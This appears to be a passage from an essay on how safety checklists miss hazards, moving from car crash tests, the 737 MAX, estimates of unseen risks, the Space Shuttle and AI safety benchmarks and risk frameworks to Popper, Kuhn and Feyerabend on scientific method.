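The small-overlap rating overstated how well the whole car protected people, but it still gave buyers some information about the driver's seat. It therefore did not become worthless, as Goodhart's law is often taken to predict for a targeted measure. In the 2023 study, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. The risk was 11% lower with an acceptable rating and 5% lower with a marginal one. IIHS was assessing its own programme, and the adjustments it lists cover vehicle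 type, weight and the driver, but not the age of the design, so other improvements in newer cars may account for part of the difference. However, the records do not identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to include all frontal crashes, which probably hides some of the benefit.

IIHS then began testing the passenger side too. The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017) reports that a car needed a good or acceptable passenger-side rating to win the institute's top award for 2018. *IIHS Increases Right Standards for Passengers in 2018 Vehicles* reports that, of the first 13 midsize cars tested, ten were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. By 2023, almost every vehicle IIHS tested was rated good on both sides.

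### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 under American airworthiness regulations, which contain hundreds of requirements. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when either of two sensors showed the aircraft's nose too high relative to the oncoming air. If the pilots countered it with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, it acted again five seconds later. On both flights, the left sensor gave a false high reading.

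Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing rated this hazard "major" in normal flight, which carries less strict design requirements than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, be able to counter it without exceptional skill or strength, act immediately to reduce the force on the controls, and follow the procedures they had memorised. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

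The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, examined the pilot response times assumed for MCAS. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the assessment allowed one second for a pilot to notice a fault and three seconds to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which a pilot should easily overcome. But the three seconds came from instructions to test pilots, who know what fault is coming and must wait before correcting it. The panel found no studies that supported the figures, and a NASA study had found substantially longer times among airline pilots, even for events they expected. The three-second figure goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly, so it may once have been more accurate.

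Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator. It moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor fault behind the movement or the fault's other effects. In the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. On Lion Air 610, the first nose-down movement lasted ten seconds before the crew countered it, and more than 20 others followed. The Ethiopian crew apparently cut the power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but while the aircraft was still out of trim. On the flight before Lion Air 610, a different Lion Air crew had met the same fault and landed safely after several MCAS activations and three checklists. The NTSB concluded that the crews on all three flights did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

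The certification rules also made a bad interaction easy to overlook. Because the MAX was a modified version of an older aircraft, the review concentrated on the changes and on "areas affected by the change". The sensors were unchanged and MCAS did not affect them, so the wording did not cover them, even though they affected MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding areas that affect a change.

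The regulations arguably omitted a hazard too. MCAS moved the stabiliser to change how the control column felt, a use that the panel says the rules had never accounted for. There is weaker evidence that Boeing optimised for compliance as a proxy for safety. Boeing introduced MCAS mainly so that the aircraft's handling at high speed would comply with the regulations, and some of the engineers who described meeting individual requirements to the panel did not necessarily appreciate the reasons for them. But the handling rules themselves serve a safety purpose, and nobody has compared tested and untested conditions as IIHS did.

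The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, wrote that compliance with every applicable regulation "does not necessarily ensure safety", because complex systems may interact in ways that nobody foresees. This is the best-known statement of the problem, but the MAX is an imperfect example of it, because the same panel doubted whether the aircraft met several of the existing rules. Boeing had not identified MCAS as subject to the regulation on cockpit equipment and human error, and the system safety assessment covered an earlier version of the software than the one the FAA certified. The FAA's office for Boeing had 24 engineers for five aircraft programmes. The panel thought closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, so applying the existing list more strictly might have been enough.

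The Indonesian investigation found still more varied causes. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, counts nine contributing factors in the final report. That report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), criticises maintenance, the crew's coordination and the lack of any information about MCAS in the crew's manuals and training. But according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, it also says that the assumptions about the crew's response "turned out to be incorrect". Of the four routes, the false assumption has the strongest support.

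When the FAA (2021) reviewed the redesigned aircraft, the first two safety issues it named were the use of a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands. Fixing these issues repairs only one aircraft model. The NTSB made broader recommendations. It asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider all the alerts that might accompany a fault, and to develop sound methods for checking what pilots will actually do.

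### Can a list include interactions?

Leveson, who drew attention to accidents in which no part breaks, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so checking each part separately cannot show that the system is safe. The 737 MAX crashes are a less clear example of this than her missile-defence case, because a sensor did give false readings, but MCAS then responded to those readings as its designers had specified.

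People can arguably list interactions like any other hazard. Boeing's engineers could easily have listed the one that mattered in a single line, such as "One sensor reads falsely high, MCAS acts repeatedly and other alarms sound." Boeing had an analysis of single and multiple failures for this purpose, which covered the loss of one sensor combined with a false reading from the other. Because Boeing already classed that combination as catastrophic, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and it never worked through a false reading from one sensor alone.

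Products have too many possible combinations of parts and conditions for engineers to examine each one. A product with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, without counting differences in timing, users or outside objects such as towels. Most combinations are harmless, and engineers have to decide which ones deserve attention. Boeing let the worst case stand for the others, an understandable shortcut that hid the case that occurred.

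Defenders of lists can do better by testing the whole product for the bad outcome. An item could require that a heater under a towel not set the towel alight, however the heater is switched on. This covers phones, timers and faulty thermostats without naming them. The panel similarly recommended assessing each aircraft function at the level of the whole aircraft, including its crew. Someone still has to think of testing the heater under a towel. The reply to Leveson therefore works for interactions that people have foreseen and for unforeseen ones that lead to an outcome they test, but people still can't know that the rest are harmless.

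### What a longer list would block

Adding an item works best against a missing hazard, although the committee usually learns what to add after someone is injured. It can also work against an optimised proxy, as it did with the passenger-side test, but makers then have an incentive to economise on whatever remains untested. Choosing the test at random may cost less than adding to the list. Suppose IIHS had announced in 2012 that it would crash one side of each car, chosen at random after the design was final. A maker who strengthened only the driver's side would have risked failing half the time, and each car would still have needed only one crash.

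Adding items to a list does little to expose a false assumption if the new items rest on the same assumption. Testing TGN1412 on a third laboratory species without the relevant cells would have produced another pass, and more simulator sessions without the alarms would probably have reassured Boeing further. Tests on human cells could have added information because they did not depend on monkeys resembling people.

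The Duff group's advice to treat one volunteer first is unusual because a clerk can check it and it needs no theory of what might go wrong. TGN1412 took effect within minutes, so even an hour's wait would have spared five of the six men, whatever the cause. But the advice only limits the damage, and only if the harm appears quickly and people stop when they see it. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying and told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. This again relied on pilots responding as expected, and the second crash came four months later.

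## Estimating how much a list leaves out

A committee may be able to estimate how often the dangers it has missed will occur, even though it can't name them. Codebreakers developed the simplest method during the Second World War, and it needs only past reports and some division.

### Counting the causes seen once

Suppose the heater committee has collected 200 reports of injuries and fires and sorted them by cause. Frayed cords account for dozens of reports, and 12 causes appear only once each. The committee wants to know the chance that the next report will have a cause not found in the first 200.

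*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the Good–Turing estimate to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of observations, which here is 12 divided by 200, or 6%.

The estimate works if the order of the reports means nothing, because the latest report is then like any other. Of the 200 reports, 12 have a cause that appears in no other report, so the latest one had a 6% chance of adding a new cause. The next report should have almost the same chance.

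Suppose a cause accounts for a share *p* of all failures. The chance that the first 200 reports miss it and the next one has it is *p*(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The chance that it appears exactly once in the first 200 is 200*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁹, which becomes *p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹⁹ after dividing by 200. The two expressions differ by one factor of (1 − *p*), which is close to 1 for a rare cause. Over all causes, the number seen exactly once, divided by 200, therefore slightly overestimates the chance that the next report has a new cause, on average by less than half a percentage point. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of observations.

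Chance affects the estimate more than bias does. The committee could easily have seen eight or sixteen causes reported only once instead of twelve, and the estimate would then have been 4% or 8%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* also gives the largest average squared error that any mix of causes can produce. For 200 reports, this corresponds to a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate, though most mixes produce smaller errors.

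A related formula, which *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) attributes to Good and Toulmin, predicts how many new kinds will appear in further observations. For another 200 reports, the committee takes the number of causes seen once, subtracts those seen twice, adds those seen three times, and so on. If those numbers are 12, 5, 3 and 1, and no cause appears an even larger number of times, it should expect about nine new causes. (In a real pile with dozens of frayed cords, the later terms can make this sum swing wildly.)

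The 6% refers to causes missing from the record, which are not necessarily missing from the standard. The committee may have written an item against a danger that nobody has reported yet, or left out one that it has seen. But if it writes one item for each recorded cause, the same causes are missing from both, and the 6% estimates how much of the current harm the new list does not cover.

The share of incidents with causes that the list doesn't cover will grow if the list works. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year, 94 from recorded causes and 6 from others, and the new items prevent 90% of the 94. About 15 incidents remain, and 6 of them, or 39%, have causes that the list doesn't cover. A rising share may therefore be a sign that the standard is working.

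### When the estimate breaks down

The calculation treats each report as an independent draw from the same mix of causes, but real reports often arrive in clusters. If 80 of the 200 came from one factory batch with a bad thermostat, the committee has in effect seen that fault once. Counting the batch as a single report leaves 121, and the estimate rises from 6% to about 10%, assuming the same fault also appears among the other 120 reports.

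Deciding which causes count as the same kind is a worse problem. If the committee files everything under "electrical" and "other", no kind appears only once, and the estimate is zero. If it treats every report as unique, since no two homes or heaters are quite alike, the estimate is 100%. The same 200 reports can also give any estimate between these. A sensible convention would count two failures as the same kind if one criterion would have prevented both. The committee needs to settle on this convention before counting, and people may still disagree about particular cases.

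The estimate also assumes that the product doesn't change. All 200 reports might concern heaters that someone switched on by hand while standing in the room. A heater with wireless controls can fail in those ways and in others, such as setting fire to a towel in an empty house, and the old reports don't show how often that will happen. The same applies to a new AI model that can use tools its predecessor could not. The old record is still useful for whatever the two designs share, but someone has to judge how much that is, because the formula doesn't measure it.

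Even when the product stays the same, more data does not remove every difficulty. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports a proof that no method can estimate the unseen share accurately relative to its true size for every possible mix of kinds. If the true share is 0.5%, an estimate of 0.1% is off by only 0.4 percentage points, but it is too low by a factor of five. That error may not matter much for ordinary injuries, but it matters a lot if the unseen failures include a disaster.

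The calculation doesn't account for severity, so the missing 6% could be scorched carpets or burning blocks of flats. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the usual results apply only to the total probability of all unseen events, not to the probability of each one. A cause behind one report in 10,000 has a 98% chance of being absent from the first 200 reports. It adds almost nothing to the 6%, but it may kill more people than any other cause.

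### Completeness uncertainty

Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment when they cannot wait for accidents to accumulate. They list the events that could start an accident, work out how equipment failures and human errors could combine after each one, estimate the probabilities and add up the results. The total covers only the sequences on the list. If an analyst assessing a heater includes a stuck thermostat and a frayed cord but not a towel draped over the heater, the total leaves out the risk from the towel.

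The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty caused by risks missing from the model. Its guidance document, NUREG-1855, separates gaps that the analysts know about from gaps that they don't. A power company may know that its model leaves out earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. There may also be no agreed method for modelling things such as the ageing of equipment or the way the company organises its staff.

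Analysts can often deal with a known gap by bounding it. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about, say, earthquakes, and if the result is still small they can leave the detailed analysis out. They can't do this for a danger nobody has thought of, because there is nothing to make pessimistic assumptions about. The NRC leaves such dangers to other protections, such as safety margins, which raises the question of how large a margin should be. (Bayesian philosophers of science have much the same trouble giving a probability to a "catch-all" hypothesis, that the truth is something nobody has proposed.)

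### The Space Shuttle in hindsight

The Space Shuttle offers an unusual chance to check how much a list left out, because after 30 years of flights NASA calculated what the risk had been at the beginning. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, adjusted the latest risk model, which included the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents, to match the Shuttle at earlier dates. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper account of what managers and engineers believed when the flights began. The other figures below come from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

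| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on a flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers at the time | 1 in 100,000 |
| Wiggins's analysis | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA engineers at the time | About 1 in 100 |
| Weatherwax's analysis | 1 in 35 |
| Hamlin's estimate for the first flight, in hindsight | 1 in 12 |

Challenger broke up on the 25th Shuttle flight, in January 1986. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight implied about a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a Shuttle in 25 flights, so a single accident is strong evidence against it. The accident is much weaker evidence against the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, which implied a 22% chance of at least one loss. The case for 1 in 12 therefore rests mainly on the detailed model rather than the number of accidents.

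Benjamin and colleagues ran the comparison again without the information that the two accidents had revealed, which indicates how much of the error came from risks missing from the analysis. They found that just before the 25th flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have given at the time. The newspaper account puts the hindsight risk for that period at 1 in 10, so a detailed assessment would have given about 1 in 50. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a further factor of 2,000. On these figures, missing or misjudged risks explain only a factor of five, and most of the managers' error had little to do with the limits of lists.

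Even the factor of five reflects more than omissions, because Benjamin and colleagues combine unknown risks with "underappreciated" ones. They classify both accidents as underappreciated risks. In the first accident, hot gas leaked past a seal in a booster rocket, and in the second, insulating foam hit the wing. A known danger can be on a list with too low a probability, and adding more items to the list would not correct that.

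On the other hand, the factor may be too low because it covers only risks that the two accidents exposed. The hindsight model still omits any serious danger that caused no loss in 135 flights and that no engineer noticed, and nobody can say how much such a danger would add.

It seems that the Shuttle's real risk could have been roughly estimated, although John Shannon, the manager of the Shuttle programme, said in an interview reproduced by collectSPACE that "there was no way to know at the time". Benjamin and colleagues count 390 failures in 4,378 rocket launches worldwide between 1957 and 1999, or about 1 in 11. Someone who ignored the Shuttle's design and guessed that it would fail about as often as other rockets would have come far closer than the managers. The near-match with 1 in 12 is partly luck, since the count includes launches after 1981 and most of those rockets carried no crew.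 But a failure rate for similar machines has an advantage over a list of causes, because it includes failures from causes that nobody had listed.

The risk also did not fall steadily as NASA gained experience. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, then sudden drops when engineers fixed problems that accidents had revealed. The redesign after Challenger reduced the risk by about 40%. NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam because of a workplace-safety directive. More debris then hit the Shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80%. An estimate from past flights may not apply to the next one, because changes made for reasons unrelated to flight performance can alter the risk.

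### How large a margin?

Benjamin and colleagues looked for similar factors elsewhere. Three accidents melted reactor cores in about 15,000 reactor-years of commercial nuclear operation. That rate, 1 in 5,000 reactor-years, is four times what the first full-scale American assessment had predicted. Only the Fukushima accident came from a risk that the assessment had covered, so the predicted rate is about right for the listed risks alone, although three accidents are a very small sample.

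Early rockets varied more. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which engineers developed in a great hurry, the total risk at the start was about ten times the known risk. For the American Atlas it was about three times. For Delta the two were roughly equal, because its engineers had started with an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Thor had failed in five of its first ten launches, which in effect exposed problems that would otherwise have been unknown in Delta. A new design seems to inherit an older one's record only where it keeps the old parts and uses them in much the same way.

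Based on this history, Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk. The margin is about equal to the calculated risk for a careful project with familiar technology, about four times as large for a new technology under schedule pressure, and up to nine times as large in extreme cases. It falls to zero after 125 flights if the failure rate has levelled off. Suppose a new spacecraft must have a total risk below 1 in 500. With a margin of four times the calculated risk, the total is five times the calculated risk, so the calculated risk would have to be below 1 in 2,500.

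Most of these categories rest on one rocket or spacecraft each, and the nuclear evidence is, in the paper's own word, "anecdotal", so I would not put much weight on the difference between a margin of two and one of four. Still, a rough multiplier is better than the usual practice of adding nothing, which amounts to assuming that the list is complete. The multiplier also discourages overconfidence in the projects with the least experience to draw on.

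### Known and unknown driving scenarios

A safety margin allows for unlisted dangers but does not identify them. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for driver assistance and automated driving, requires developers to look for them. It covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but misidentifies a low moon as an amber traffic light.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios, then change the design or restrict where the car may drive. They look for unknown hazardous ones through methods such as long road trials and randomised simulations. Once they find the moon problem, it becomes a known hazard that they can fix and test. Finally, they must argue that the risk from both groups is acceptably low.

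This scheme doesn't show how large the unknown group is, but road trials can put an upper limit on how often it is likely to cause trouble. If hazardous surprises happened once per million kilometres on average, a car would have only about a 5% chance of driving three million kilometres without one. Completing that distance without a hazardous surprise is therefore decent evidence that the rate is lower. But the trial has to resemble the roads and weather that customers will meet. Because a software update may create new hazards, the developer should, strictly, restart the count after each update, which is hard if updates come out every month.

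### What 210 AI safety benchmarks test

A benchmark for an AI model is usually a set of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks using a known/unknown scheme named after Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary. This scheme classifies risks by whether people working on AI safety are aware of them and whether anyone understands them, whereas ISO 21448 classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous.

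| Class | Benchmarks | Example of what they test |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns: predefined, documented risks | 170 (81%) | Toxic language, using established prompts |
| Known unknowns: expected but poorly understood | 33 (16%) | New ways around a model's safeguards, found by automated search |
| Unknown knowns: understood elsewhere but neglected in safety testing | 5 (2%) | Behaviour on data unlike the training data |
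| Unknown unknowns: unforeseen behaviour | 2 (1%) | Herding among interacting AI agents |

The five benchmarks on neglected problems may show where improvement would be easiest. Researchers in other parts of machine learning have studied these problems for years, so safety testers need only read more widely to learn about them. Yu and colleagues also found that only 72 of the 210 benchmarks include an explicit statement of their blind spots.

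The researchers built their sample by searching major machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues, plus a preprint server, for papers with words such as "safety", "fairness" or "red teaming" alongside "benchmark". They kept papers in English that introduced a relevant benchmark. Two researchers coded ten items independently and discussed their differences. The whole team then revised the rules and divided up the benchmarks, and a second person checked each assignment. After 160 benchmarks, further batches of 10 to 15 showed no new patterns, and the team stopped at 210.

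This stopping rule is similar in spirit to Good–Turing, as the team inferred from a run with nothing new that little remained to find. The inference covers only papers the search could reach, and a benchmark for a strange new danger might not use any of the expected words. The sample isn't random either, so 81% is not an estimate for all benchmarks, and Yu and colleagues say their exact counts indicate trends rather than precise measurements. Some classifications are also debatable. For example, an automated search for new jailbreaks looks for unknown attacks, but the harm it is meant to prevent is usually familiar.

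Benchmarks are poorly suited to finding unforeseen behaviour, because researchers use them to compare models on the same questions and so must choose the questions first. This makes the 1% share for unforeseen behaviour less alarming than it sounds. Outside raters also score AI developers on open-ended probing by experts and other searches for unknown risks, but these mostly produce no benchmark and so aren't counted. The figures show that a model with excellent benchmark scores has passed tests for mostly familiar dangers, but not how much effort goes into looking for others.

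Nor do they show how many unforeseen dangers exist. The table could look the same whether there were none left or hundreds.

### Comparing lists with one another

Another approach is to collect many lists and compare them to see what each leaves out. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is such a collection for AI, and a team at MIT keeps it up to date. The December 2025 version added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). By March 2026, the collection contained 1,725 entries from 74 documents, which the team had sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains, from privacy breaches to environmental harm.

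The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covers one. The broadest covers 20, which still leaves out four kinds of danger described in other published work. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems themselves.

A framework can have low coverage for good reasons. Someone writing one for language models may reasonably leave out the environmental impact of data centres, just as the heater committee left out stables. The average also gives a minor subdomain the same weight as a catastrophic one, and Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks are. They did not have two people code every entry or test whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. But a company that believes its framework is comprehensive could learn a lot by comparing it with the 24 subdomains,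 which Slattery and colleagues recommend using as a checklist in design reviews.

The comparison cannot reveal a danger that is missing from all 74 documents, because the team built the 24 subdomains by changing an existing classification until it fitted the risks in those documents. A framework could cover all 24 subdomains and still omit such a danger. "8 out of 24" is a share of what people have published, and the share of all real dangers must be lower if any remain undiscovered.

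The repository's rules for including documents probably further delay the listing of new dangers. Slattery and colleagues excluded papers about a single category of risk because they wanted broad classifications. That was reasonable for their purpose, but a new danger is likely to appear first in a paper about that danger alone. It would enter the repository only after someone had put it in a broader list.

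In principle, the overlap between lists gives an estimate of how many dangers they all miss. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and check what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose one group lists 20 dangers of heaters and another lists 15, with 10 in common. The second group found half of the first group's dangers. If it also found half of the dangers the first group missed, its 15 are half of the total, which would be about 30. The two lists together contain 25, so about five are missing from both.

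This works only if the groups find dangers independently. If the second group had read the first list and repeated 14 of its dangers, the same calculation would give a total of about 21. The two lists together would also contain 21, so almost nothing would seem to be missing. People who write AI risk frameworks read and cite one another and have similar training, so they probably overlook some of the same dangers, much as tests on monkeys and mice both failed to reveal the danger of TGN1412. Groups with different backgrounds who wrote their lists without seeing each other's would give a more accurate estimate, and might also find some of the missing dangers.

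## Whether science follows a fixed method

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1930s about whether rules set in advance can govern discoveries that nobody foresaw, much as engineers argue about safety lists. They use "methodology" to mean the rules scientists follow to test, accept and reject theories. If science had a fixed method in the fullest sense, any two people who applied it to the same evidence would judge a theory the same way, and the method would never need to change.

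### Popper's rules

Karl Popper, an Austrian-born philosopher, argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientists differ from astrologers and other theorists in the rules they follow. He reasoned that a thousand copper bars that expand when heated do not prove that all copper does, but a single bar that shrinks refutes the claim. He concluded that scientists should propose theories that rule out a great deal, try hard to refute them, and give up the ones that fail.

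A theory's supporters can always find a way round a refutation, for example by saying that the copper bar tested was impure. Nola and Sankey (2000), in *After Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend*, explain that Popper allowed an assumption that saves a theory only if it makes the theory more testable. Supporters may therefore suggest that the bar contained another metal, because a chemist can check it. They may not say that some copper bars are just odd, because that does not make the theory more testable.

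The early Popper regarded such rules as conventions that scientists adopt to keep theories open to testing and revision, not as truths of logic or discoveries made by observation. Nola and Sankey report that he later defended his methodology by arguing that it fitted the work of Newton, Einstein and Bohr and excluded that of Marx and Freud, which he thought unacceptable as science.

Popper's scientific method was only a method for criticising theories that somebody had already invented. According to Nola and Sankey's *A Selective Survey of Theories of Scientific Method*, he used to begin his lectures by telling students that scientific method does not exist. He meant that there is no method for discovering a theory, or for establishing that it is true or even probably true.

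### What a failed prediction refutes

In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem described a difficulty for any fixed method. A theory rarely yields a prediction by itself. Astronomers who predict where a planet will be use the law of gravity, but they also assume that they know which bodies are pulling on the planet and that their telescopes are accurate. The prediction follows from the law together with everything else they assume. If it fails, they can conclude only that the law or at least one of their assumptions is false.

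By the 1840s, Uranus was not where astronomers expected it to be under Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier, a French astronomer, kept the theory and gave up the assumption that all the planets were known. He calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Mercury's orbit was also slightly wrong, and Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. This time the error was in Newton's theory, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

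Popper's rule allows both of Le Verrier's proposals, since astronomers could look for either planet. That seems right, because both were reasonable at the time. But it means astronomers could not use the rule to decide whether to blame the theory or the assumptions.

The rule is also hard to apply when an assumption that saves a theory takes a long time to test. Copernicus noticed that if the Earth orbits the Sun, the stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. Nobody could see a shift, so he supposed that the stars were extremely far away. He was right, but as Nola and Sankey point out, astronomers did not observe the shift until three hundred years later. They mention the case in connection with the philosopher Paul Feyerabend's objection that such a rule needs a time limit for testing. Without a limit, the rule excludes very little, because a supporter can always promise a future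 test, but a limit of fifty years would have excluded Copernicus's correct answer.

If the evidence doesn't settle which theory to keep, one common response is to bring in further criteria, such as simplicity or generality, as Longino describes in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*.

### Kuhn's five criteria

The American historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn examined how far such criteria can take a scientist. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, an essay published in 1977, names five characteristics of a good theory:

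- accuracy: its consequences agree with existing experiments and observations
- consistency: it contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories
- broad scope: it explains more than the facts it was designed for
- simplicity: it brings order to facts that would otherwise seem unconnected
- fruitfulness: it leads to new findings

Kuhn did not think the list was exhaustive. He accepted as fully as his critics did that scientists share these criteria, and his argument starts from that premise. Supporters of rival theories all want accuracy and simplicity, so their disagreement cannot come from one side ignoring these criteria.

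His next premise is that each criterion is imprecise, so two people can apply it differently without either making a mistake. Simplicity, for example, had at least two meanings in the choice between Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much labour in either system. But to explain the general pattern of a planet's motion, including why it sometimes seems to go backwards, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Copernicus's system was simpler only in the second sense, and professional astronomers, who spent their time calculating positions, had more reason to care about the first.

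Kuhn adds that the criteria conflict. A moving Earth contradicted the accepted explanations of why stones fall and how water pumps work, so consistency favoured Ptolemy, while one kind of simplicity favoured Copernicus. Accuracy did not settle the choice, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Accuracy alone can also support each of two rival theories. The oxygen theory of burning accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more.

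When criteria conflict, a scientist has to weigh them to choose a theory, but the shared list contains no weights. Suppose two astronomers agree that Ptolemy's theory scores 9 out of 10 for consistency and 4 for simplicity, and that Copernicus's scores 3 and 8. If the first astronomer gives consistency 60% of the weight and simplicity 40%, Ptolemy's theory comes out ahead, 7 to 5. If the second gives consistency 30% and simplicity 70%, Copernicus's does, 6.5 to 5.5.

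Kuhn concluded that the criteria work "not as rules, which determine choice, but as values, which influence it" (quoted in Sankey, *The Problem of Rational Theory-Choice*). The criteria still matter, because a theory that scored worse than its rival on all five would have little to recommend it. Kuhn also thought some disagreement was useful. If every scientist used the same procedure, they would all abandon an old theory at the same time, or all keep it, and nobody would develop the alternative long enough to find out whether it was any good.

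Some critics said Kuhn had reduced theory choice to mob psychology. He called this a total misunderstanding, since he had never denied that scientists have good reasons. John Norton, a philosopher of science, makes a narrower complaint in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*. He argues that people may choose their values freely and legitimately disagree about them, but two people who disagree about a fact cannot both be right. Calling accuracy a "value" makes it sound optional. This objection to the word seems fair, but it weakens Kuhn's argument less, because the argument needs only the premises that the criteria are vague and that they conflict.

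Sankey defends Kuhn by arguing that scientists can disagree and all be rational. In the early twentieth century, one geologist might have accepted continental drift because it explained matching rocks and species on different continents, while another might have rejected it because nobody knew what could move a continent. Both would have had relevant reasons. But not every reason is good enough, because criteria can themselves be faulty. Researchers accepted drug trials in which only the patients didn't know who was getting the drug, until they learned how much expectations can affect the results.

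The philosopher Samir Okasha draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories X, Y, Z, simplicity ranks them Y, Z, X, and scope ranks them Z, X, Y. Two criteria out of three put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X, so a majority vote produces no overall winner. Arrow showed that no way of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of a few conditions that look reasonable. Okasha argues that the criteria therefore cannot determine a choice at all. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* replies to him by drawing on Kuhn's own claims about the subjective part of the choice. Arrow's theorem also concerns rankings, and the two astronomers escaped it by using scores on a common scale, although it is hard to say what makes a point of simplicity equal to a point of consistency.

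### Feyerabend and Galileo

Feyerabend, an Austrian who had studied with Popper, attacked the rules one at a time in *Against Method* (1975). He argued that breaking any rule of method, however sensible, sometimes advances knowledge. *Thou shalt not take sides* (2015) lists some of the rules he examined, which forbid scientists to use ad hoc hypotheses (assumptions whose only purpose is to save a theory), try ideas that contradict reliable experiments, or propose inconsistent hypotheses. He found that scientists regularly broke all of these rules.

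His main case was Galileo's defence of Copernicus. One of the best arguments against a moving Earth was that a stone dropped from a tower lands at its foot. In Italy, the Earth's rotation would carry a tower eastwards at more than 300 metres a second, and a stone takes about three seconds to fall 50 metres. If the stone fell straight down while the tower moved, it should land about a kilometre to the west. A scientist who followed the rule against contradicting reliable observations would have abandoned the idea that the Earth moves.

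Galileo instead reinterpreted the observation. He argued that people notice only motion they do not share, so a stone already moving east with the tower keeps pace with it and appears to fall straight down. This required a new account of motion. According to Feyerabend, Galileo had little independent evidence for it and adopted it because it saved Copernicus's theory. He then made it persuasive by presenting it as something his readers already knew from travelling in ships and carriages.

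Feyerabend said much the same about the telescope. If Copernicus was right, Mars and Venus should vary in brightness far more than they do to the naked eye. Through a telescope, they varied about as much as his theory predicted. But Galileo had no satisfactory theory of why a telescope should be trustworthy when pointed at the sky, and some people who looked through his in 1610 could not see the moons of Jupiter he had reported. On this account, Galileo supported one doubtful idea with another, and both turned out to be largely right.

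Galileo arguably had better evidence than Feyerabend allows. Anyone could check a telescope by looking at a distant building and then walking up to it, and by 1611 other astronomers had seen Jupiter's moons. Dropping a ball from the mast of a moving ship tests the new account of motion without assuming anything about the Earth. Still, Galileo held on to the view that the Earth moves before he could answer some of the strongest objections to it, which is all Feyerabend's argument requires.

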